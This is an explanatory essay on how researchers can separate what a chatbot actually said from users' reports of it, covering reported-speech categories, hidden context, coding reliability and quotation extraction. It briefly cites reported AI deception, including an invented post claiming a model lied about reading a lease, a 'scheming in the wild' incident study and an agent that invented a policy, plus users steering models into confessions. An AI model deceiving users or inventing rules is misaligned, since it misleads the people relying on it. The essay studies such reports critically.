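# Separating what a model said from what users report it said

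## Model outputs and reports of them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to text. The companies that operate them store the conversations, but outsiders can seldom read them. Much of what the public knows about how chatbots behave in daily use therefore comes from users, who post screenshots, describe odd replies on forums and complain to journalists. These reports mix the model's words with the user's. Anyone who wants to learn about the model from them has to separate the two, and then decide how much to rely on the model's words as evidence.

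An invented forum post illustrates the difficulty:

> It lied to me about my lease. I uploaded the PDF and asked if there was anything odd in it. It said "I have read all 14 pages and found no unusual clauses." I signed on Friday. On Sunday I found a £900 exit fee on page 11. When I went back and asked, it more or less admitted it had never opened the file. It just wanted me gone. I've attached a screenshot.

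The screenshot is cropped at the top and bottom and shows one line of a reply: "Yes. I lied to you." It doesn't show a user message, a model name or a date.

A researcher can be certain from this that someone published the account. It is plausible that the writer used a chatbot to check a lease and missed a fee, since the story is ordinary and the writer gains little by inventing it. The post does not support the claim that the model wanted anything. The screenshot may be the weakest evidence, though most readers would take it for the best, because the writer could have got that line by demanding a confession.

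### Six categories of reported text

The table defines the terms a researcher needs to analyze such a post. "Reporter" here means whoever gives the account, journalist or not.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim output | The exact text a model produced in a given conversation | The whole reply about the lease, as it stands in the company's log |
| Quotation | Words a reporter presents as the model's exact words, whether or not they are | "I have read all 14 pages and found no unusual clauses" |
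| Paraphrase | The reporter's own wording of what the model said | "it more or less admitted it had never opened the file" |
| Narration | The reporter's account of what happened, including motives given to the model | "It just wanted me gone" |
| Fabrication | Text presented as model output that no model produced | "Yes. I lied to you", if the writer made the image in an editing program |
| Elicited output | Real model output that the user asked for or steered towards, often shown without the steering | "Yes. I lied to you", if the user had typed "Admit that you lied" |

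A careful reader can tell quotation, paraphrase and narration apart from the wording of the post alone. The wording doesn't show whether a quotation is verbatim output, because the reader did not see the original conversation. This is why "Yes. I lied to you" appears twice in the table. Elicited output is also verbatim, but the problem with it is what the reporter left out.

Real reports also mix these categories. One student in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) recalled that a model asked to summarise a scientific paper "included fake statistics and references". This both paraphrases and judges the output, and readers can't recover the summary's wording from it. On OpenAI's community forum, a user in the thread *Issue: Silent model downgrade* quoted a reply, "The current model is GPT-5.5-mini", copied a line from a debugging panel that appeared to record the same switch,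 and asked why the company was "silently" downgrading the model. The quotation and the panel line are evidence about which model answered, while the claim of a silent downgrade is the user's narration.

The programmer Simon Willison describes a popular form of elicitation, the "screenshot attack," in which users force a chatbot to answer yes or no to a controversial question. Willison (2026) reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic responded by adding an instruction that lets its model Claude decline the one-word answer and explain why.

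### From the model to the screen

A model's answer depends partly on the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the company places before the conversation and the chat window does not display. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours. A single sentence in it can reverse an answer. Willison found that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current US president, because the model would otherwise deny it on the basis of older training data. Anthropic does not apply its app prompts to the API, which programmers use to connect their software to the same model. A programmer could therefore have recorded a genuine denial that an app user would struggle to reproduce.

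Willison calls Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products. But Anthropic publishes only one version for each current model, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. The published text also omits descriptions of the tools the model can call.

Users can also add material that readers of a report don't see. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that users can write standing requests that ChatGPT applies to all chats, with a limit of 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid ones. That is enough for "be blunt, and own up at once when I catch a mistake", an instruction that would make the confession in the lease post close to the user's own text. Memory uses less deliberate input. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that when the feature is on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved details, stored files and connected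 apps such as Gmail. A list of sources may appear under a reply, but OpenAI warns that it "may not show every factor that shaped a response". Without this context, a reader can credit the model with a habit that came from instructions the reader never saw.

Next, the model generates the text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything in front of it, the model assigns a score to each token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. A procedure known as a decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the process compactly, here without their subscripts:

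*Y* ~ *D*(*P*(· | *S*))

*S* is the state of the system: the user's goal, the conversation so far, memory and retrieved documents, the available tools, and outside conditions such as files and the clock. *P* is the model's token probabilities given that state, *D* is the decoder, and *Y* is the finished output. The sign ~ means "is a draw from". A screenshot shows part of *Y* and at most a small part of *S*.

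Decoders commonly use sampling, which means picking tokens at random according to their probabilities. This is one reason why two people who type the same prompt get different replies. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token passage could take about 9.5 × 10⁹³ forms, though the model makes most of them very improbable.

Removing the random draw does not fully remove the variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting at which the decoder should always take the top-scoring token. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because servers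 process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are, and batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the parts of the software responsible, all 1,000 replies were identical. Users of a commercial chatbot cannot make that change. Because replies can vary, it is a mistake to assume that a single one is the model's usual answer.

A reply may also come from a different model than the user thinks. In autumn 2025 the news site The Decoder reported that ChatGPT was passing individual messages on emotional topics to a stricter model without notifying the user. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that companies can also change a model without changing its name. Disclosure practice can change even within one firm. Anthropic's June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5, quoted at the time by Willison, described limits on help with developing frontier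 models that would "not be visible to the user". Researchers objected that hidden limits could distort their evaluations. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised and began visibly switching to an older model for requests it suspected of distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs). An Anthropic support page on its Opus 5 models also describes a notice when the model switches and a label on the reply naming the model that answered. A user who crops a screenshot can cut off both, and readers may then attribute the reply to the wrong model.

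A chat window may not be a full record of what happened, because users can edit an earlier prompt or ask for a new answer (regeneration). Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* lists three options under one regeneration button: "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". The last two steer the reply without adding a typed message to the conversation.

ChatGPT used to show a count of the versions under each answer. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user ZhurinovBeket complained that the counter had gone and that each new answer made the previous one vanish. Another participant confirmed that "Try again" now replaces the old reply. In a related thread, *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT*, a user described repeatedly editing one opening prompt to hold as many as 20 branches of discussion in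 a single chat. A screenshot of any one branch would look like the whole chat. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such features make the idea of a "true" interaction history ambiguous. The practical danger is that a user who wanted a shocking reply may have discarded nine dull ones and reported only the tenth.

### From the screen to the dataset

Users choose what a screenshot includes. A crop can remove the prompt, the model label or the second half of a reply that withdrew the first, and Xing and colleagues note how easily people can forge the image. Even an honest screenshot is biased, because people take it when something surprises them. In *troubling AI*, a 2024 call for screenshots, Gray and three other researchers observed that screenshots emphasise the situational and temporary side of an interaction over "behavioural patterning".

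The user who posts the image adds a caption that interprets it. The lease post opens with "It lied to me", so readers see the screenshot with that interpretation in mind. If the user typed the sentence about the 14 pages from memory two days later, the quotation may be inaccurate. Other users then copy the image without the caption, or retell the story without the image, and one event starts to look like several. Duplicates are common even in curated data. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reduced 895 reports to 698 separate incidents by merging them.

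Researchers' choices about how to collect reports affect which ones they find. A search for posts that contain an image and a word such as "lied" will find the lease post but miss a calm account of the same failure. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when some events are more likely than others to enter the data.

The last step is coding, the assignment of each report to a category, and a coder may record narration as though it were output. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incident records with what companies disclosed about such risks, shows how far removed a code can be from any conversation. One record concerns Snapchat's chatbot My AI, which posted an unintelligible two-toned image to the app's Stories feature in August 2023. The study codes the harm as psychological and supports the code with the phrase "which some Snapchat users found disconcerting",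 a writer's summary of how users felt. This summary is adequate for a study of corporate disclosure, but it would be poor evidence about anything the chatbot wrote to anyone.

### Four questions to keep apart

People arguing over posts like the one about the lease tend to treat four separate questions as one, and evidence that settles one question may not settle the others.

Whether a model produced these words is a question of provenance, the traceable history of a record from the model's output to the researcher's copy. The lease screenshot has no such history, so the confession could be verbatim output or a fabrication. Its plausible tone isn't evidence for either, because forgers imitate plausible replies.

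A brand name in a caption is weak evidence of which model produced an output, because companies route messages to different models and update those models. In the forum thread about the downgrade, the panel line is better evidence than the quoted sentence naming GPT-5.5-mini, provided the user copied the line accurately. The software that handled the request presumably wrote the panel line, whereas the sentence is itself generated text and could be wrong.

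The meaning of a model's output depends on the input it responded to. "Yes. I lied to you" means almost nothing after an order to confess, but it means more after an open question about page 11. The relevant input includes the system prompt, custom instructions and memory as well as the user's last message, so even a complete view of the chat window shows only part of it.

A single conversation, however well authenticated, cannot show how often a model behaves in a certain way. Calculating a rate requires the total number of interactions in which the behaviour could have occurred. If a model gives an alarming reply once in 10,000 conversations, a million conversations would produce about 100 such replies, enough for many forum posts, while a sceptic who tried the prompt 20 times would almost certainly see none. Percentages drawn from posts do not measure this rate either. *Technically Love*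 (2026), a study of Reddit discussion about romance with AI companions, placed 665 posts, or 20.2%, in a group on risky and undesired bot behaviour. That figure describes what people chose to write about, and the share of companion conversations that go wrong could be far lower, or higher.

### Who works from such reports

Different professions need different answers from this list. Courts usually care about one conversation. Xing and colleagues recount that in *United States v. Rinderknecht*, an affidavit cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries as a sign of intent, so the user's side of the record mattered most. The plaintiffs in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* submitted complete conversation records and argued that the outputs themselves contributed to the harm, so the exact words and what prompted them are central.

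Journalists more often start from many complaints and take them to the company. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, for example, drew on Reddit threads about model switching. Incident monitors, who keep public lists of AI failures, rely heavily on the resulting news stories, and academics then use the lists. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, cites entries from the AIAAIC incident repository with titles such as "Cursor AI support agent invents user policy". The word "invents" is an editor's description of an incident first reported as a complaint, and it now appears in a scholarly reference list.

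These groups use reports because they mostly can't get the conversations themselves. The companies control how they store and present conversation histories, and privacy limits what they could release. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that partnerships with the companies may meet legal or commercial obstacles, whereas anyone can collect public posts. The companies read user reports too, and OpenAI says feedback plays an important role in its model updates. But a company that receives the lease complaint can look up what the model wrote about those 14 pages, if it has kept the log and its privacy rules allow, while an outside researcher has only the post.

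## Coding a written report as quotation, paraphrase or narration

A researcher who has only the post can still work out what its writer claims the model said. Doing this for hundreds of posts requires rules that two people would apply the same way. Linguists have spent decades describing how people report each other's words, and their categories supply most of those rules. Software can also find quotations and identify their speakers, although it has mostly been designed for and tested on newspapers and novels.

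### Forms of reported speech

Suppose a woman says to a man, "I wasn't here yesterday, you idiot." Lancaster University's *What happens when speech is presented* lists four ways to report this. A witness can repeat the sentence, write that she told him she had not been there the day before, write that she pointed out his error, or write only that she spoke severely to him. The second version omits her exact words and the insult, the third also omits the content of her statement, and the fourth also omits the fact that she was correcting him.

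The linguists Geoffrey Leech and Mick Short developed a scale of forms for reporting speech in *Style in Fiction* (1981). Lancaster University's *Speech presentation checksheet* gives a slightly revised version with five forms. The table applies these five to chatbots and adds mixed quotation, which combines two of them.

| Form | What the reporter passes on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report of voice | That the model produced words, perhaps with the topic | It went on and on about backups. |
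| Report of a speech act | What the model did with its words, perhaps with the topic | It refused. |
| Indirect speech | The content, in the reporter's words | It said that it had deleted my file. |
| Free indirect speech | The content, in words that may be the reporter's or the model's | It was so sorry. It would never touch my files again. |
| Mixed quotation | The content in the reporter's words, with a fragment in quotation marks | It said my file was "permanently unrecoverable". |
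| Direct speech | The content and, apparently, the exact words | It said, "I deleted your file." |

To put a sentence into indirect speech, a reporter changes its tense and pronouns, turns questions and commands into statements, and removes swearing and other colourful language. The checksheet gives five sentences about rain, one of them vulgar and one in French, that could all be reported as "You said that it was raining heavily". Similarly, a user who writes "It said that it had deleted my file" could be reporting that a chatbot said "I deleted your file" or "The file appears to have been removed during cleanup", in which the chatbot accepts no responsibility.

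Free indirect speech keeps the reporter's tense and pronouns but may borrow the speaker's expressions, usually without an "it said" to mark them. Novelists and angry users often use it for irony. In the table's example, "so sorry" could be the model's phrase or the user's sarcasm, and a coder can't tell which from the grammar.

A report of a speech act is even less specific. "It refused" could describe a flat "I can't help with that", a request for more details, or an error message from the software around the model.

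A mixed quotation, which puts only part of a report in quotation marks, commits the reporter to the exact words inside the marks. Maier (2014), in *Mixed quotation*, gives the example of a report that Perry called climate change a "contrived phony mess". The report is true only if Perry used those three words in that order, so the reporter can't sensibly add "but he didn't use those words". Maier calls this the verbatim requirement, but describes "verbatim" as vague and dependent on context. In conversation, a version without the hesitations may count as verbatim, while a scholar studying another scholar's text may insist on every comma. Some reporters adjust the pronouns inside the marks to fit their own sentence. Research on model behaviour usually needs the scholar's standard, because "I deleted the file" and "I may have deleted the file" are different admissions.

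Direct speech and the marked fragment of a mixed quotation count as quotation, while indirect and free indirect speech count as paraphrase. Reports of voice and of speech acts count as narration, along with everything else the reporter says about events and motives. Paraphrase and narration are the hardest to separate, because a report like "it refused to translate the letter" also conveys some of what the model said. One workable rule is to code a span as paraphrase if a coder with the full transcript could point to a sentence in it and say whether the report states the same thing. If the coder would first have to decide what counts as, for example, refusing, the span is narration.

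### Why quotation marks do not guarantee exact wording

People often use direct speech for words that nobody said. In *Introducing constructed dialogue in Greek and American conversational and literary narrative*, Tannen (1986) argued that most dialogue in everyday stories is like this, and called it "constructed dialogue". The evidence came from recordings of people telling stories to friends. One speaker attributed a single line to "all the Americans". A mother quoted herself telling her children that she would stay out of the water and that they should go on the ferris wheel, combining two different outings in one remark. A doctor describing a night in an emergency room said, "I'm like 'Get the hell out of here'". Tannen suggested that this may be what the doctor was thinking or would have liked to say.

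*Reported Speech in Storytelling* lists further cases from later research, including hypothetical remarks and summaries of what someone said. All of these have the grammar of direct speech.

Tannen also counted how speakers introduced such lines. Of 84 in the American stories, 36 came with a form of "say", 11 with "go" ("and she goes") and seven with "be like". Another 22 had no introduction, because the speakers changed their voice to play the character. A search for "say", "tell" and "ask" would have found only 40 of the 84. Written posts will differ, partly because writers can't change their voice in this way, but the informal cues are common online and they affect coding. Tannen observes that "be like", if its literal meaning plays any part, suggests the kind of thing a person was saying or thinking. So a user who writes "it was like 'oops, my bad'" makes a weaker claim about the wording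 than one who writes "it said".

In *Quotations as Demonstrations* (1990), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig explained quoting by comparing it with acting something out. A person who imitates a friend's limp shows how the friend walks, and nobody assumes that the friend was wearing the same coat. Similarly, a person who quotes shows selected aspects of what someone said, which can include the tone, the attitude, the gist or the exact words. The linguist Philippe De Brabanter points out that this account also explains why people can quote without quotation marks, since a demonstration needs no special grammar.

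Some scholars concluded from such work that linguists should stop treating direct speech as faithful to an original. *Revisiting the notion of faithfulness in discourse presentation using a corpus approach* (2002), which draws on fiction, news and biography, argues that how faithful it is depends on context. This is the better starting point for posts about chatbots, because Tannen's argument rests on the limits of memory for spoken words, whereas a user can copy a chatbot's reply from the screen. One user may paste a reply exactly while another retells an argument from memory, and both may use quotation marks. A coder should therefore record that the reporter claims exact wording, and leave open whether the claim is true.

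### Coding a post span by span

Because a single post usually mixes these categories, coders should work with spans, meaning continuous stretches of text.

News researchers already have a scheme for this. PARC 3.0 is a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators marked every attribution. *Provenance for Linguistic Corpora Through Nanopublications* (2020) describes its three components as source, cue and content. *Assessing Partisan Traits of News Text Attributions* (2019) defines them: the source is the person to whom the writer attributes the content, the cue is the phrase that links the two, typically a verb such as "said" or "argued", and the content is the assertion or quote itself. For posts about chatbots, a coder can adapt the scheme as follows:

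1. Mark the span that carries the reported content. One span may lie inside another, as in a mixed quotation.
2. Name the reported speaker, which may be the model, the user, another person or a different piece of software.
3. Copy the cue exactly, with any hedge such as "basically" or "more or less".
4. Identify the grammatical form from the table above.
5. Assign the category of quotation, paraphrase or narration.
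6. Note whether the post includes a record of the conversation, such as an image, a shared link or an exported chat.

*FactAppeal* (2025), a labelling scheme for factual claims in news, uses similar nested spans and separate tags for direct and indirect quotes. It also stores each span's position in the text as character numbers, which is worth copying because it lets anyone find the exact passage a coder labelled.

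Consider this invented post:

> It basically told me my file was gone. It said "I panicked." Then it lied about the backup.

| Span | Reported speaker | Cue | Form | Category | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| my file was gone | Model | "basically told me" | Indirect speech | Paraphrase | None |
| I panicked. | Model | "said" | Direct speech | Quotation | None |
| it lied about the backup | Model | "lied" | Report of a speech act | Narration | None |

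The word "basically" indicates that the model put it differently. "Gone" might mean that the model had deleted the file, moved it or failed to open it, and the coder should not choose among these meanings.

The user puts "I panicked" in quotation marks and uses a plain "said", which presents the phrase as the model's exact words. It could still be constructed dialogue, or part of a longer sentence such as "You could say I panicked, though I don't have emotions." The post also omits the question that came before it. If the user had attached a screenshot of the reply, the last column would change to "image", but the category would stay the same until someone authenticated the image.

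In the remark about the backup, the user claims that the model made a statement about the backup, that the statement was false, and that the model knew it was false or meant to deceive. The user does not report what the model said, so a reader can't tell whether it said that a backup existed or that it didn't. A coder can note "implied statement, content unknown", but should not try to reconstruct the statement.

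Real posts contain informal cues, habitual speech and quotation marks used for scorn, and coders need rules for these before they start. In "it was like 'oops, my bad'", the grammar is direct speech, but the user hasn't clearly claimed the exact words. Coding the form as direct and the category as paraphrase records both facts. A line that covers many occasions, such as "it always goes 'great question!'", needs a flag for habitual speech because it doesn't report a single reply. In "it 'helped' me with my taxes", the scornful "helped" is the user's own word, so it counts as narration.

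Users also report what a model did not say, as in "it never told me it had deleted anything". *eRST* (2024), a framework for analysing how the parts of a text relate, gives these negative attributions their own label. They should have one here too, because a coder has to read the entire conversation to check them but can confirm a positive claim from a single message.

The end of a reported passage can also be unclear. If a user writes "It said the file was gone. There was no way to get it back", the second sentence may be the model's claim or the user's conclusion. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) describes a Czech corpus used to test whether this confusion makes readers disagree about how sentences connect. Five annotators labelled each of its 512 short passages, 221 of which contain verbs of saying or thinking. It is still a hypothesis that the confusion causes the disagreement,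 but the ambiguity is easy to find in complaints. A cautious coder ends the span at the last sentence with a clear cue and marks the next one as uncertain.

### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people apply the rules separately and get different results, the codes reflect the people as much as the posts. The usual check is to have both code the same spans and compare. The simplest measure is the proportion of spans on which they agree, but this can flatter them, since two people who assigned codes at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

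κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*A* is the agreement that the coders reached and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on everything and 0 when they do no better than chance.

Suppose two coders sort 200 spans into quotation and everything else:

| | Coder B: quotation | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: quotation** | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| **Coder A: other** | 15 | 80 | 95 |
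| **Total** | 105 | 95 | 200 |

The two coders agree on 170 of the 200 spans, so *A* is 0.85. Each coder chose quotation for 105 spans, or 52.5% of them, and "other" for 47.5%. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have picked quotation with probability 0.525 × 0.525 and "other" with probability 0.475 × 0.475. Their sum, *E*, is about 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.70, which means the coders achieved about 70% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

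The correction matters most when one category is rare. If the coders had agreed on only 5 quotations and 165 other spans, with the same 15 disputes each way, they would still have agreed on 85% of the spans. But each would have chosen "other" 90% of the time, which raises chance agreement to 0.82 and cuts kappa to about 0.17. A researcher could not then trust the coders to recognise a quotation.

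Kappa assumes that both coders labelled the same units, but with spans they may not have. One coder might mark "my file was gone" and the other the whole sentence. *NightmareDiscourseBench* (Carroll, Kirilloff and Leigh, 2026) therefore reports agreement on which passages to mark separately from agreement on how to label them. Two students marked speech, thought and embedded documents in 12 samples of difficult fiction, and a specialist in narrative theory settled their disagreements. On average the students agreed on 96% of the passages to mark, but on only 79.5% for Samuel Richardson's *Pamela*, a 1740 novel without quotation marks. When both had marked a passage, they gave it identical sets of labels 88% of the time. These percentages are not corrected for chance. Nearly 90% of the marked passages were speech, so two people choosing a main label at random in those proportions would have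 agreed about 80% of the time.

Coders can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because kappa measures only how consistently they agree. If both mistake scare quotes for real quotations, they will agree on those spans. Reading through the disputed spans (30 in the example) helps because they often share a cause. If most of them involve "was like", the coders need a clearer rule for that phrase and a fresh sample to test the rule on.

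### Automatic extraction and speaker attribution

Coding by hand is slow, so a study of many thousands of posts will probably need software. The software has to find the passages that report someone's words (extraction) and identify whose words they are (attribution).

The simplest programs use fixed rules to extract whatever lies between quotation marks, then look nearby for a name and a verb such as "said". Trained systems learn the patterns from text that people have labelled, such as PARC. *Assessing Partisan Traits of News Text Attributions* describes both approaches in news research, and notes that informal reporting makes the problem much harder than finding strings between quotation marks. News also supplies the most data. *Quotegraph* (2025), which maps who talks about whom in the news, describes its source, Quotebank, as the largest available quotation corpus.

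Carroll and colleagues tested how well a program can find speech using only quotation marks. They ran BookNLP, a popular tool for analysing fiction that works this way, on four hand-labelled collections. Their main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of extracted passages that are correct) with recall (the share of correct passages that the program finds). A perfect score is 1. BookNLP's average for each collection ranged from 0.74 to 0.88, but scores varied widely between books. In the collection with the lowest average, it did very well on three novels and scored only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the other three. A program that relies on quotation marks misses every line of dialogue in *Pamela*. It also picks up phrases that no character says, such as "not the thing", which Edith Wharton's narrator puts in quotation marks for irony.

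*Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) describes a system for identifying the speaker of each quotation, trained on 22 novels with more than 35,000 labelled quotations. The system reads passages of up to 2,000 tokens, scores each mention of a character as the possible speaker of each quotation, and picks the highest. Scoring all the quotations in a passage together, rather than one by one, raised accuracy from 92.6% to 94.5%. The table shows the share of quotations that three systems attributed correctly in novels they had not trained on.

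| System | All quotations | Named speaker ("Sarrasine cried") | Pronoun or description ("she said") | No speaker given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues' joint system | 94.5% | 99.3% | 95.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3-8b, a language model | 89.8% | 94.9% | 93.1% | 81.8% |
| BookNLP+, an earlier trained system | 78.5% | 98.6% | 70.2% | 66.4% |

Llama-3-8b is a small model from 2024, so its result is a poor guide to what the best current models could do. It was also slow, taking about 7 to 47 minutes per novel, while the new system's main calculation took less than half a second. All three systems had the help of a hand-made list of each novel's characters. In a more realistic test without that list, the new system scored 77.5 on a different measure, compared with 68.1 for standard BookNLP.

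None of these tests used forum posts. A complaint about a chatbot has fewer speakers than a novel, which should make attribution easier, but other features of the text cause trouble:

- **Missing marks.** A user may write "it goes oh no I panicked and wiped it". A program that depends on quotation marks finds nothing.
- **Pasted output.** A user may paste three paragraphs of a reply with no marks around them. If the reply quotes a clause from the user's lease, the program extracts the clause and ignores the reply.
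- **Quoted prompts.** In "I typed 'delete nothing' and it deleted everything", the only quotation is the user's own. A study that treats every quotation as model output would attribute the instruction to the model.
- **Text from elsewhere.** Users quote error messages, buttons and each other. Many forums display a quotation from another member as an indented block, and some users format pasted output the same way.

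Even "it said" can be ambiguous, because "it" may refer to the model, the app or a document. A program's published score on novels therefore can't replace a test on the posts. The researcher should code a random sample of posts by hand, run the program on the same sample, and report its precision and recall. This is worth doing separately for each forum, since their formatting differs.

### Checking quotations that a language model extracts

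A language model can handle many cases that fixed rules get wrong. A researcher can give it the coding instructions and a post, and ask for a table of spans. It may recognise pasted output by its style, and infer from the story that "delete nothing" was the user's prompt.

The model generates the text of each span instead of copying it from the post, so it can correct a spelling mistake, complete a fragment or produce a quotation that the post doesn't contain. The most damaging error would be changing a report's category. For example, given "It basically told me my file was gone", a model might return the quotation "Your file is gone." That quotation is plausible, but it makes a paraphrase look like evidence of exact wording.

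Research on related tasks shows the risk is real, though it does not give a rate for forum posts. *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) had several language models identify how a novel's narrator describes each line of speech, for example with the verb "whispered" or the adverb "softly". The models received five worked examples and the paragraphs on either side of the quotation. Most did fairly well, but they still invented answers, especially adverbs. Discarding answers with low confidence scores removed some errors but also some correct answers.

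*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar coding task, in which a model linked each sentence of an answer to its evidence and labelled the link as quotation, compression or inference. Automatic checks rejected about 40% of the results, leaving 14,183 of 23,655. The checks looked for several faults, including wrong answers, badly formatted records and nonexistent sources, so the 40% is the share of unfiltered results that failed for any reason, not the rate of invented quotations.

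One precaution is to have the model select the sentences to quote and let software copy them. The software numbers the sentences of the post, the model returns only the numbers of those to quote, and the software copies the corresponding text. The wording then can't change, although the model may still choose the wrong sentence. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested a similar method on long documents. They asked models for the numbers of the sentences that supported an answer, then checked whether those sentences alone produced the same answer. On average, they did in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Newer models may do better, and finding a quotation in a short post is easier than finding all the evidence for an answer.

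If the model does return text, the researcher can search for it in the post. The search takes little computation, so the researcher can check every passage instead of a sample. The program should first remove differences that don't matter, such as curly versus straight quotation marks and extra spaces. If it then finds an exact match, it can save the passage's position and keep the post's version of the text. However, an exact match isn't enough to code the passage as "quotation". "My file was gone" appears word for word in the invented post, where it is a paraphrase, so a person or a second program also has to check the cue and the punctuation around the match.

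When there is no exact match, an approximate one can show whether the model made a small copying error or invented the passage. Carroll and colleagues used indel similarity, which counts the single characters that a program must insert or delete to turn one string into the other. In its usual form the calculation is:

similarity = 1 − *d* / (*m* + *n*)

Here *d* is the number of insertions and deletions, and *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two strings. Carroll and colleagues accepted any score of 0.9 or more, which is reasonable for checking whether a program has found a line of dialogue in a novel but too lenient for deciding what a model said. Changing "I did not delete the backup" (27 characters) to "I did delete the backup" (23 characters) takes four deletions, so the similarity is 1 − 4/50, or 0.92, and the altered sentence passes despite having the opposite meaning. A human coder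 should review any passage with an approximate match, and a passage with no close match should be removed from the dataset.

Asking another language model whether the two versions are equivalent doesn't solve the problem. Lin and colleagues found that models were about 94% accurate at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing, but some of their instructions told the model to accept paraphrases. That is sensible when comparing answers, but it's wrong for checking quotations.

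The researcher also needs to keep a copy of the post as it appeared on the day of collection, because users edit and delete their posts. An exact match with that copy shows only that the dataset reproduces the user's words accurately, and the user may still have misquoted the model.

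## How accurately people repeat what was said to them

A user can misquote a model without lying, because people quickly forget the exact wording of most sentences but remember the meaning longer. When later asked for the exact words, they tend to build a new sentence from the meaning. A quotation in a post is therefore more reliable if the writer copied it than if they wrote it from memory.

### Memory for wording and for meaning

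In an experiment from a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, published in 1967, 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage, they heard a test sentence and said whether it was identical to one in the passage or changed. Some changes altered the meaning, while others altered only the form, for example by switching between active and passive voice. The test came either immediately after the original sentence or after another 80 or 160 syllables, roughly 50 to 100 words.

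When tested immediately, listeners recognised every kind of change well. After 80 syllables or more, they did little better than guess on changes of form but still noticed changes of meaning. Chatbot replies often run past 100 words, so a user could forget the form of an early sentence before reaching the end, although the user, unlike the listeners, can reread it.

Recalling a conversation is harder than recognising a sentence. *How We Remember Conversation* (Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, 2018) reviews experiments in which people talk, wait, and then report everything they can remember. Researchers compare the reports with a recording by counting idea units, the smallest pieces of speech that carry information or feeling. People typically recall between 0% and 20% of them. In an experiment by Stafford and Daly, participants recalled 10% of a seven-minute conversation after a five-minute delay,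 with individual scores among the 128 participants ranging from 0% to 40%. In an experiment by Ross and Sicoly, people recalled 6% of their own statements and 3% of their partner's after three or four days.

People leave out details they are unsure of, so what they do report is more often right. One experiment in the review found errors in only 7% of what people recalled. But Ross and Sicoly found that only 56% of the statements people attributed to their partner were accurate, and this figure is the most relevant to reports about chatbots. The most common errors were attributing to the partner things participants had read before the conversation or conclusions they had drawn themselves. A user who has read about chatbots that lie, and who infers that this one lied, could make both mistakes.

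People do remember some exact wording. The review describes an experiment by Hjelmquist in which people could tell exact transcriptions of a conversation from paraphrases. They had to see the words to do this, however, so a user might recognise the model's sentence in a log but be unable to reproduce it from memory in a post.

### John Dean and the Nixon tapes

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom have a recording to compare with someone's memory. John Dean's testimony is a famous exception. In June 1973 Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, told a Senate committee about dozens of meetings on the cover-up of the Watergate burglary. Soon afterwards the committee learned that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in the Oval Office. In *John Dean's Memory*, Neisser (1981) compared Dean's account of two meetings with transcripts the White House had released.

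| Dean's testimony | Transcript |
|---|---|
| On September 15, 1972, Nixon opened the meeting by saying that Dean had done a good job. | Nixon opened with "You had quite a day today, didn't you?" and praised Dean only later. |
| At that meeting, Dean warned that the cover-up might unravel. | Dean predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise". |
| On March 21, 1973, Dean told Nixon that a cancer on the presidency would kill the president unless someone removed it. | Dean spoke of a growing cancer "close to the presidency" but did not say it would kill Nixon. |
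| On March 13, 1973, Nixon said, "A million dollars is no problem." | On March 21, Nixon said "You could get a million dollars" and, later, "There is no problem in that". |

Neisser concluded that hardly a word of Dean's account of the opening of the September 15 meeting was true, and that even the gist was wrong. Dean described the meeting as he wished it had gone. Yet he was right that Nixon knew about and approved of the cover-up. He also gave the gist of the first hour of the March 21 meeting accurately, probably because he had prepared that hour as a report and had gone over it many times since.

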